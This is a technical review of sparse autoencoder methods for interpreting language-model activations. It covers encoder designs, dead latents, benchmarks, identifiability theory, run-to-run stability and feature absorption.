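An L1-trained encoder uses one number to indicate both whether a feature is present and how strong it is. The L1 penalty helps the encoder determine which features are present but makes its estimates of their strength worse. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' Gated autoencoder computes the two separately. A gate outputs 1 or 0 for each latent, a second calculation gives the latent's strength, and the latent's value is the product of the two. The penalty applies only to the gate.

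Both calculations use the same reading direction up to a scale factor, so the design needs only two extra numbers per latent. The gate is a step function, which passes no gradient back to the weights. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore apply the L1 penalty to the positive part of the gate's input. They also add a third loss term that penalizes the error in reconstructing x from the gate's inputs through a frozen copy of the decoder. This increases the computation per training step by up to 50 per cent.

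They gave the ordinary autoencoders 50 per cent more latents to keep the comparison fair. On models with up to 7 billion parameters, the Gated version typically needed about half as many active latents for a similar effect on the model's predictions, and it removed the shrinkage. According to Shi and colleagues, most of the improvement came from better directions and only a small part from correcting the strengths. In a small blind study, human raters found the latents of the two versions about equally interpretable.

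### TopK and dead latents

Gao and colleagues removed the L1 penalty. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so training only has to minimise the reconstruction error. Researchers can set the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. TopK gave better reconstructions than L1 training at the same sparsity, and the margin grew with dictionary size. Refitting the latent values did not consistently increase them.

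TopK does not remove interference, however. In the three-direction example with two active features, TopK with k = 2 still gives each feature an activation of 0.5. With k = 1, it sets one of the two activations to zero.

TopK also doesn't prevent dead latents, which have stopped responding to any input. An inactive latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training to reduce the reconstruction error doesn't adjust it. A latent that is inactive on every input therefore stays inactive. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not been active for 10 million tokens, and found that up to 90 per cent of latents died without countermeasures.

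To reduce the number of dead latents, they started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that every latent initially reads the same direction it writes. They also added an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents with the largest values to reconstruct the error left by the active latents. This gives the dead latents a gradient and moves them towards whatever the rest of the dictionary misses. With both remedies, only 7 per cent of latents were dead in a dictionary of 16 million trained on GPT-4. The *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries use the same auxiliary loss, and almost all have a negligible number of dead latents. The latents are therefore in use, but they may not match features of the model.

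Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues address another weakness of TopK, which can select a latent with a long encoder row or a large offset even if its direction matches the input poorly. Their version applies a learned linear transformation to the input, then uses the same unit-length direction to read and write each latent, so only the quality of the match matters. It beat the available alternatives on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, but the gains on a second benchmark were marginal. They tested it on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small.

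### Letting the number of active latents vary

TopK uses the same number of latents for a comma as for a word with a complicated meaning. BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, fixes only the average number per token. For a batch of 4,096 tokens and an average of 32, it keeps the 131,072 largest values in the whole batch, regardless of how many come from each token. But a token's active latents can then depend on which other tokens are in the batch.

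BatchTopK's extra flexibility may not improve reconstruction. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 latents and an average of 32 active. TopK explained 68.1 per cent of the variance in the activations, and BatchTopK 68.0 per cent.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, so no latent's activity depends on other latents or other tokens. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and the rest become zero. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, 0.2 becomes 0 and 0.5 stays at 0.5. An ordinary ReLU with an offset of −0.3 would also remove the 0.2, but it would reduce the 0.5 to 0.2. JumpReLU can remove weak interference without distorting strong signals. A Gated encoder is mathematically a JumpReLU encoder if its two calculations share a reading direction.

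The JumpReLU loss penalises the number of active latents directly. Small changes in a threshold usually leave that number unchanged, so training relies on an approximate gradient based on values close to the threshold. McDougall and colleagues penalise the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target. They also penalise latents that are active too often. At its strongest, this second penalty eliminated every latent active on more than 10 per cent of tokens.

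It isn't clear which of these designs is best. McDougall and colleagues consider JumpReLU slightly better than the alternatives, while Gao and colleagues found TopK best overall. Koriagin and colleagues' JumpReLU dictionary explained 76 per cent of the variance, but with about 100 active latents per token instead of 32, so they did not treat this as evidence that JumpReLU was better. Shi and colleagues note that published comparisons of Gated and TopK also differ in dictionary width, quality measures and how they handle dead latents.

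### Training on the model's predictions

All these designs try to reconstruct the activation vector, and squared error gives most weight to the directions that vary most. Some of those directions may hardly affect what the model does next. In 2024, Braun and colleagues proposed end-to-end training, which uses the model's predictions as the target instead. It replaces the activation with its reconstruction, runs the remaining layers, and minimises the KL divergence, which measures how far the new next-token probabilities are from the original ones.

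Shi and colleagues describe an example from that work in which an ordinary sparse autoencoder had 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction, while a version trained on the model's predictions and its later activations had two. Altering that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output, so most of the 593 latents described something that had little effect on it. With the same number of active latents, end-to-end training also led to less than 45 per cent as much damage to the model's predictions as ordinary training.

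Training only on the final predictions has serious drawbacks, however. Different random starts gave different latents, and the reconstructed activations led to the same predictions through different computations in the later layers. Matching predictions therefore don't establish that the model still computes them the same way. One way to discourage such changes in computation is to train the autoencoder to match the later activations too. For a few of their dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues compromise by training on reconstruction first, then briefly fine-tuning on a mixture of reconstruction error and KL divergence.

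### How much the reconstruction captures

Even good dictionaries leave a substantial part of the activations unexplained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B left 23 per cent of the variance unexplained. It had about 16,000 latents, with 38 active on average. For GPT-2, quadrupling the dictionary from about 32,000 to 128,000 latents only reduced the unexplained share from 17.7 to 14.6 per cent. Koriagin and colleagues fitted a curve to their results for Llama 3.1 8B. With 32 active latents, the curve levels off at 76 per cent explained, even with unlimited dictionary size and training data, though this is extrapolated from dictionaries that reached at most 72 per cent.

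Replacing the activations with their reconstruction can seem to harm the model's predictions a little or a lot, depending on the comparison. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a common score called loss recovered, which is 100 per cent for a perfect reconstruction and zero for replacing the activations with zeros. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent dictionary scored 98.2 per cent on GPT-4. But replacing the whole stream with zeros does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction can get a high score. Gao and colleagues therefore also measured the harm in terms of training compute, and by that measure it was large. An ordinary language model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute would have the same prediction loss as GPT-4 running on the reconstruction.

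### Labelling the latents

Once the dictionary is trained, researchers run it on new text and record where each latent is active. *Qwen-Scope* describes a common way to label latents in bulk by giving a language model passages that strongly activate a latent and having it summarise what they have in common. Researchers interested in a particular property can instead look for latents related to it by comparing average latent values on texts with and without that property.

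McDougall and colleagues test the labels automatically. A language model writes an explanation from passages that do and do not activate a latent. The model then gets the explanation and a shuffled list of passages, and predicts which ones activate the latent. Latents that activate less often tend to score slightly higher.

A label can score well even when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" covered all of these examples, so it scored well on a measure that mostly rewards coverage, even though it was wrong about every other use of the word. Finding such mistakes requires passages that fit the label but don't activate the latent. Gao and colleagues also looked at randomly chosen activations, instead of only the strongest ones, and found that many of the latents for GPT-4 were not yet adequately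 monosemantic.

Another way to check a latent's label is to intervene on the latent. In one example in *Qwen-Scope*, a model answering an English prompt unexpectedly switched to Chinese. The team ranked the latents by their activation on the faulty answer and found a strongly active one labelled as Chinese. When they suppressed it during generation, the model answered entirely in English. This is better evidence for the label than a list of matching passages, although a single example can't show that the label is complete.

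### Residual stream or MLP output

Researchers can train the same kind of autoencoder on the output of an MLP layer or of the attention heads. The residual stream contains everything the embedding and earlier layers have written to it, except what other layers have since cancelled, so one dictionary can find features regardless of which component produced them. A dictionary trained on an MLP layer's output covers only what that layer adds, but it identifies the layer that produced a feature, which a residual-stream dictionary can't do by itself.

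Reconstruction errors also matter more in the residual stream, because every later layer depends on it. If we replace an MLP output with its reconstruction, the rest of the stream is unchanged. McDougall and colleagues found a similar share of unexplained variance at all three sites, but residual-stream reconstructions consistently worsened the model's predictions more.

By contrast, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* that, in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, reconstructions of the residual stream and MLP outputs preserved predictions better than those of attention outputs. Part of the disagreement may arise because McDougall and colleagues recorded attention before its final linear transformation, while He and colleagues recorded it afterward. In the 4-billion-parameter model, dictionaries for MLP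 outputs in the middle layers explained noticeably less variance than those for the residual stream or attention outputs.

Another drawback of using the residual stream is duplication. If a feature is written at layer 5 and lasts until layer 25, separate dictionaries for those 21 layers may each learn a latent for it. Nothing in their training links these latents, so researchers have to match them afterwards.

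A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in 2024, avoids some of this by using one set of latents for several layers. It adds up readings from the layers to get the latent values, then reconstructs each layer with a separate decoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc,₁x₁ + W_enc,₂x₂ + … + b_enc)

x̂ₗ = W_dec,ₗ z + b_dec,ₗ

Here x₁ and x₂ are the stream's values at the first and second layers covered, and l stands for any of these layers. A feature that persists across layers needs only one latent, even if its direction changes between them. Shi and colleagues report that, on an 18-layer model, the crosscoder had a lower loss than separate dictionaries with the same total number of latents. With large amounts of computation, however, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the separate dictionaries to reach the same loss.

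Some crosscoder latents had decoder vectors with substantial norms at most layers. This could mean several layers build up the feature together, or one layer creates it and later ones amplify it. The basic crosscoder is poorly suited to distinguishing these cases because it can use later layers to reconstruct earlier ones. A weakly causal version prevents this by having each latent read from one layer and write only to that layer and later ones.

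McDougall and colleagues trained weakly causal crosscoders on four layers of each Gemma 3 model. They didn't cover every layer because the number of decoder weights grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. To save time, they started from trained single-layer dictionaries. Simply joining these produced many latents for nearly the same concept at different layers, so they went through the layers in order and skipped latents that closely matched ones they had already chosen.

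### From small models to large collections

Researchers have studied sparse coding with learned, overcomplete dictionaries since the 1990s, originally for images. In 2023, two groups drew wider attention to sparse autoencoders as a tool for interpreting language models. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied them to the MLP neurons of a one-layer model, and Cunningham and colleagues applied them to other small language models.

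Dictionaries became much larger within a year. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained one with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, of which only about 12 million were live. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens of text, and about 15 million were live. They also found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same reconstruction error.

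Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, also from 2024, provides dictionaries for models that anyone can download. Its more than 400 sparse autoencoders cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at three sites, and selected layers of the 27B model. Training them took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. According to the release, many of the latents probably overlap, so the total number of latents is not a count of distinct features.

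Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers every layer of the base and chat versions of the five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Most of the dictionaries have about 16,000 or 256,000 latents, and four layers of each model also have residual-stream dictionaries with a million latents. The collection includes transcoders and uses a training method called Matryoshka, in which the first part of a dictionary must also reconstruct the activations by itself. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), calls it the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab to date, as far as the company knew. To produce it, the company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters.

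The main collections from 2026 use narrower dictionaries but cover newer models. *Qwen-Scope*, released in May, has residual-stream TopK dictionaries with about 32,000 to 128,000 latents for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, including two that divide their MLP layers into experts. In June, He and colleagues described dictionaries for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models, covering all three sites in every layer of the two smaller models. Unlike the Gemma and Qwen teams, they trained on public text, which makes their work easier to reproduce, but they had not yet released the weights when they published the paper.

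Recent work has looked for ways to reduce these requirements. Each residual-stream vector in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, so at two bytes per entry, 1.28 billion vectors take up about 10 terabytes. Koriagin and colleagues tested whether a smaller sample, reused many times, would work as well. For a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, 20 million vectors used 64 times each came within half a percentage point of the best explained variance. A dictionary of about 128,000 latents needed 160 million vectors. Reuse can't help if a feature never appears in the sample. If a feature occurs once in 10 million tokens and the tokens are independent, a sample of 20 million has about a 14 per cent chance of missing it.

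Mendoza-Smith reduced the number of learned values in the decoder by allowing each column only a few nonzero entries, at positions fixed before training. With seven such entries per column, a dictionary for Qwen2.5-3B had 1/293 as many learned decoder values as an ordinary dictionary and kept 84 per cent of the ordinary dictionary's loss-recovered score.

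## Testing whether the learned directions are the model's own

Since nobody knows a language model's true feature directions, researchers have to test learned dictionaries indirectly. They train autoencoders on synthetic activations built from known directions, compare trained dictionaries with random ones, and see whether repeated training runs agree. Good reconstruction often isn't enough to determine the directions, but researchers have also proved conditions under which it is.

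### When reconstruction determines the directions

Suppose a model stores two features along perpendicular directions a and b, and every text contains both features in varying strengths. The activations then fill the quarter-plane between a and b. Two latents along a and b can reconstruct every activation exactly, but so can two latents in the same plane that are slightly further apart, so minimizing reconstruction error doesn't favor the true directions. If each text instead contains only one of the features, and the autoencoder may use only one latent per text, only latents along a and b can reconstruct every activation exactly.

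Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe the problem in general form. If the columns of W are the true directions and z lists the feature values, the activation is Wz. For any invertible matrix M, the activation also equals (WM)(M⁻¹z), so a different dictionary, WM, with feature values M⁻¹z produces the same activation. Sparsity helps identify the true directions because, for most choices of M, the new values are no longer sparse.

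Even with the true dictionary, two sparse lists of feature values might produce the same activation. If at most k features are active at once, two such lists differ in at most 2k entries, so each activation has only one such list if every set of 2k or fewer directions is linearly independent. The three directions in a plane from the earlier example fail this test for k = 2, because they are linearly dependent. Sparse optimisation could recover two active features there only because we assumed that feature values are never negative.

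Recovering the directions also requires varied data. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proved a uniqueness theorem with three conditions. First, every activation must be an exact sum of nonnegative multiples of at most K of the M feature directions. Second, no combination of up to 2K directions may come within a fixed margin of cancelling out. Third, for every set of K features, there must be inputs with only those features active, in proportions so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all.

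Under these conditions, no dictionary that meets the same margin and reconstructs the activations exactly can use fewer than K latents per input. Such a dictionary with fewer than M latents must use at least 2K of them on some input. One with exactly M latents and at most K active must be the true dictionary, except possibly for the order of its entries. Peng and colleagues compare this to inventing words. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk could save effort by using one word for both. But to describe a tree alone, they would need that word plus another meaning "without the sidewalk", which is no shorter than using separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

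Real dictionaries don't meet these conditions, because no finite set of texts is rich in the required sense and trained autoencoders never reconstruct activations exactly. The theorem also doesn't rule out dictionaries with more latents than the model has features. Peng and colleagues therefore proved a second result about dictionaries that are too small and reconstruct activations only approximately. Such a dictionary approximately recovers the most common features if the permitted number of active latents is right, any two features sometimes occur apart, and the error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Larger dictionaries also recover less common features. The result doesn't show that training gets close enough to the lowest possible error, and finding the best dictionary is computationally intractable in the worst case.

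### Synthetic activations with known directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of them. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity (the dot product of two directions of length one) above 0.8 with any latent. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for every input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

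They also tried a more realistic version in which the most common features were active on about 6 per cent of inputs and the rarest on about 3 in a million. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common features. The good reconstruction is less surprising here, because the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all feature activity. Explained variance therefore barely reflects whether a design recovered the rare features, which are the majority.

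This is a hard test. By the earlier compressed-sensing formula, even with the directions known, sparse optimisation would need about 100 dimensions to decode 20 active features out of 3,200, and only 100 are available. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features produce cross-talk of about 0.45, compared with a signal of about 1. An autoencoder that fails here might still succeed on less crowded activations.

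Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the errors came from the encoder or the dictionary. They left certain combinations of features out of their synthetic training data, then tested on those combinations. Given the true directions, FISTA, a sparse-optimisation method, recovered the feature values so well that a classifier trained on them was about 97 per cent accurate on the new combinations, even with 10,000 features. But replacing the encoders of sparse autoencoders with FISTA, while keeping their learned dictionaries, hardly improved recovery, because many of the learned directions were substantially wrong.

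They also tried classical dictionary learning, which alternates between using FISTA to find the feature values and adjusting the directions to fit them. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, 10 of them active, the average correlation between recovered and true values rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 with 1,000 training examples. Sparse autoencoders did not reach the same accuracy even with more data. But classical dictionary learning also did poorly at larger sizes. With 5,000 features, its directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. So learning large dictionaries remains unsolved, and a better encoder alone would not fix it.

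A better encoder can make the directions worse. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compared five autoencoder designs. The one that chooses latents one at a time, by matching pursuit, had the best reconstructions but learned poor directions. As the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, it explained more of the variance, but its directions matched the true ones less closely. The encoder's extra flexibility let it use accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error.

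The SynthSAEBench data are larger and more realistic than most earlier synthetic tests. They contain 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space, and about 34 are active at a time. By the same rough estimate as before, the cross-talk is about 0.2. Of the features, 10,880 belong to trees in which a specific feature, such as "dog", can be active only when its parent, such as "animal", is active. Features with the same parent are never active together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training dictionaries with only 4,096 latents, because they expect language models to have more features than any dictionary has latents.

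Each latent was scored as a detector of the feature closest to it. The best autoencoder design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. Logistic regression trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. A single dot product with a threshold can therefore read these features well, and the shortfall comes from what the autoencoders learned. The data also satisfy the linear representation hypothesis by construction, so exceptions to it can't explain the shortfall.

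### Too few or too many active latents

Researchers have to choose L0 without knowing how many features are active, and a wrong choice can make wrong directions optimal. Take two features along a and b, each with strength 1. Half the texts contain only the first feature, and the other half contain both. Suppose the autoencoder can use only one latent per text. A dictionary with the true directions then leaves a squared error of 1 on each text that contains both features. A dictionary with one latent along a and another along a + b reconstructs every text perfectly, so training will favour a latent that mixes the two features.

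Now suppose each text contains exactly one of the features, but the autoencoder may use two latents. Latents along a − 0.3b and b − 0.3a give perfect reconstructions, because a is 1.10 times the first plus 0.33 times the second, and b is the same with the two swapped. The true directions also reconstruct perfectly, so TopK does not favour them. An L1 penalty would, because with decoder columns of length one, the latent values add up to 1 for the true directions and about 1.49 for the wrong ones.

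Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied L0 from 15 to 45 on the SynthSAEBench data. At higher L0, latents missed fewer occurrences of their features but produced more false alarms. An L0 of about 25 suited most designs, which is lower than the 34 features active in the data, presumably because the dictionaries were too small to cover all of them. Peng and colleagues found in simulations that the choice of L0 matters but leaves some flexibility.

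Reconstruction error is a poor guide to the right L0 in a language model, because it usually keeps falling as L0 rises. Choosing the dictionary with the best reconstruction therefore tends to give too many active latents, though choosing the sparsest one may give latents that mix features.

### Networks with partly known features

Some trained networks have features that researchers can list in advance. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers that had learned to play chess and Othello from records of moves. Each board position has many known properties, such as whether there is a knight on f3. For each property, they found the latent that predicted it best, then averaged these latents' F1 scores. For chess, the average was 0.48, compared with 0.98 for linear probes trained on labelled positions and 0.11 for autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised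 transformer.

The autoencoders had clearly found something the chess model learned in training, but they were far from isolating every property that a probe could read. This gap may not mean the autoencoders failed, because a model may store the board in different terms from the ones researchers choose, as the earlier Othello probes showed. A dictionary that found the model's own terms would then score badly.

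In the same year, Makelov, Lange and Nanda studied a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They used labelled examples to build a reference dictionary of features for the task. Sparse autoencoders learned interpretable features for the same task, but editing those features controlled the model's answers less well than editing the reference features did.

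### Random directions as a control

If a test measures whether an autoencoder has learned the right directions, an autoencoder with random directions should do badly on it. Korznikov and colleagues trained several such autoencoders as controls on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with 73,728 latents. The table gives their results for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160.

| Version | What training can change | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
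|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Everything | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | The encoder, and decoder directions within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | The encoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | The decoder and the activation threshold | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most relevant latent, and guessing would score 0.5. The causal editing test, RAVEL, copies some latent values from one subject to another. For example, a successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended attribute and success at preserving the others.

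Korznikov and colleagues also tested automated labels for 200 latents from each version. Predictions from the labels were 90 per cent accurate for the fully trained version and about 87 per cent for the soft-frozen one. Some labels were abstract, such as words for kindness and other positive traits. The team concludes that good scores on these tests can't establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful directions, and describes this as a criticism of the evaluations rather than of sparse autoencoders.

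Some controls are much more random than others, and the soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained autoencoder in causal editing and labelling. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to that start, so training can align it substantially, though not closely, with an arbitrary feature. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces that 0.6 to about 0.3, the causal editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

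With the decoder fully frozen, the score was only 0.55. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, since it would preserve every attribute and change none. Causal editing at layer 12 therefore seems to depend on what the decoder has learned. At layer 19, all versions, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test couldn't distinguish them.

In probing, a dictionary with completely frozen decoder directions scored within 0.03 of the fully trained one, a result that is harder to discount. A dictionary has tens of thousands of latents, so at least one is likely to correlate with almost any concept. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, fully trained autoencoders beat the controls by a statistically significant margin in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on causal editing, and all 30 on explained variance. Training therefore usually helps,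 but often by too little for a good score alone to show that the directions are right.

### How reliable the standard tests are

Several of these tests belong to SAEBench, the collection researchers most often use to compare designs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six SAEBench measures. He repeated each measure on one autoencoder with different random seeds and tracked the scores of other autoencoders through training. He also compared three of the measures with the ground truth in the SynthSAEBench data.

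Two of the measures failed badly. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, such as a set in which every doctor is male. It then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much bias disappears. In the synthetic test, Chanin included a perfect dictionary with the true directions and exact feature values. At the standard setting of ten removed latents, 11 of 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than this dictionary. With 500 removed latents, better autoencoders tended to get worse scores (rank correlation −0.64).

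Targeted probe perturbation removes latents to damage a classifier for one category, such as a profession, and checks how much this affects the classifiers for other categories. At the standard setting, its scores did not correlate with how well the learned directions matched the true ones. When Chanin removed 500 latents, both measures also fell during training, which would imply that untrained autoencoders are better. He recommends that researchers stop using these measures.

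Probing scores tracked the quality of the directions better, with rank correlations of up to 0.87. But with only 16 latents, accuracy on single features was already above 99 per cent for almost every autoencoder, although their average cosine similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The most reliable measure was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Repeating it on the same autoencoder changed the score by only about 0.2 per cent.

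Chanin could not compare automated labelling or causal editing with ground truth, because synthetic activations have no text to label and no language model to edit. Part of the causal editing measure was as repeatable as the best version of probing. But the frozen controls show that a test can give the same result twice and that result may still be weak evidence about the directions.

Small differences between designs are especially hard to detect. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder from three seeds each and compared them on 34 scores. Only seven of the scores distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, the best variant was different for each seed. Many published improvements are about this small, so a single training run is weak evidence for them. The training comparisons all used Gemma 2 2B, and other models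 might give different results.

### Whether training runs agree

If an autoencoder recovers the model's own directions, two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on the MLP outputs of several models, using the same data in the same order. They paired the latents of two runs to maximize total cosine similarity, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent in the other run and both similarities were at least 0.7.

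For Pythia 160M, the two runs shared 42 per cent of about 32,000 latents. For Llama 3 8B, they shared only 30 per cent of about 131,000. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of latents still appeared in only one. Larger dictionaries and a higher L0 reduced the agreement, and longer training increased it. Latents that appeared in only one run were often interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the latent matched to it in the other run had a vague label and was almost unrelated. A single dictionary therefore misses features that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

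Results for the residual stream are less pessimistic, at least in a small model. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 latents, 64 of them active at a time. On average, a latent from one run had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, while 10 per cent were unstable and reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

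Unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones and mostly responded to superficial patterns such as punctuation or parts of words. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to make up for their lower activity, still did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. So the latents that matter most for the model's behaviour tend to be the ones that recur across runs.

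Some disagreement between runs may arise because they find the same region of the space but divide it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues demonstrated this with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, using 80 ordinary feature directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. Different runs nearly always recovered the 80, but a latent for the features in the plane had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing, because the runs could find the plane without agreeing on the directions within it.

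In GPT-2, the unstable latents also concentrated in a smaller region whose main directions were similar from run to run. But the region's effective dimension was still about 60 per cent of the full 768, and a random subspace of that size would also capture about 60 per cent of the squared length of a typical direction. The researchers say this mechanism may not explain every unstable latent.

The share of unstable latents also depends on the type of sparsity, as the two-feature example suggests. Raising the number of active latents in TopK from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5 to 12 per cent, although it improved the reconstruction. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents, but they explained only 83 per cent of the variance with 62 active latents, compared with 89 per cent for TopK with 64. With more training, TopK's unstable share levelled off at about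 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

Agreement between runs also distinguishes trained models from random ones better than automated label scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised GPT-2, many latents still got good scores for their labels, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. Stability is therefore some evidence that a latent reflects what the model has learned. It doesn't show that the latent's direction is right, because every run can make the same mistake. In the example with too few active latents, the training objective would favour a + b in every run. Similar starting weights can also produce misleading agreement. According to Paulo and Belrose, Google DeepMind used the same random seed for every dictionary in the first Gemma Scope collection, which may make features from neighbouring layers look more alike than they are.

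Peng and colleagues propose that much of the variation comes from dictionaries being too small. By their theory, every run should recover the most common features, and dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. This fits the finding that stable latents are active more often. They tested the idea with dictionaries of 512 to about 131,000 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In dictionaries of about 4,000 latents, about 70 per cent of the latents had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their latents. For principal component analysis, the figure was usually zero and never more than 15 per cent.

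These results are hard to explain if the directions are mostly accidents of training. But they come from embedding models, and matching latents show only that the dictionaries are consistent with one another. The theory also predicts that rare features will be missing, and those may be the ones that matter to a researcher looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

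## Split, absorbed and missing features

The dictionary that best combines low reconstruction error with few active latents often doesn't have one latent per feature, even when every feature is a single direction. Some features may not be single directions, and every dictionary leaves part of the activations unexplained.

### How a specific latent absorbs a general feature

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along a unit vector a and the word "short" along a perpendicular unit vector b. The first feature is present on 10 per cent of tokens and the second on 1 per cent, and every token with the second also has the first. If each feature has its own latent, only the first latent is active on 9 per cent of tokens and both are active on 1 per cent, so the average is 0.09 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.11 active latents per token.

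The general latent can instead read a − b while still writing a. It then responds as before when "starts with S" occurs alone, but its dot product with a + b is zero, so it is inactive on "short". The specific latent still reads b, but now writes a + b. Every reconstruction is still exact, and the average falls to 0.10 active latents because no token activates both. This is absorption, in which the specific latent takes over the general feature on its own tokens and the general latent is inactive there even though its feature is present.

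Training can reach this solution gradually. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) proved that if a general latent reads a − δb and a specific latent writes b + δa, the reconstruction is exact for every δ from 0 to 1, while the sum of the latent values falls steadily as δ rises. Their proof lets decoder columns grow longer than one. If we fix the length at one, the specific latent needs a value of 1.41 on "short", and the average sum is about 0.104. This is below 0.11, so an L1 penalty still favours absorption. TopK has no such penalty, but absorption frees one of its k places for another latent, which can reduce the error.

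In a toy model with four perpendicular features, an autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When a specific feature could occur only alongside a general one, the general feature's latent did not activate if the specific feature was present. This absorption was only partial when the general feature varied in strength, because one latent can't represent two strengths that change separately. In that case, the general latent stayed weakly active as a correction, at 0.22 instead of 1.

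Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a language model using a spelling task, where the right answer is known for every token. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few worked examples and asked for the first letter of a word. They also trained linear probes to read the first letter from the residual stream and compared them with the best-matching latents in Gemma Scope dictionaries. No dictionary did as well as the probes. As in the synthetic tests, dictionaries with a lower L0 had fewer false alarms but more misses.

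One latent at layer 3 detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it added roughly as much of the S direction to the residual stream. Ablating it affected the model's spelling of "short" far more than ablating any other latent. When the researchers removed the S direction from this latent before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the letter S from a latent that would normally be labelled as detecting the word "short".

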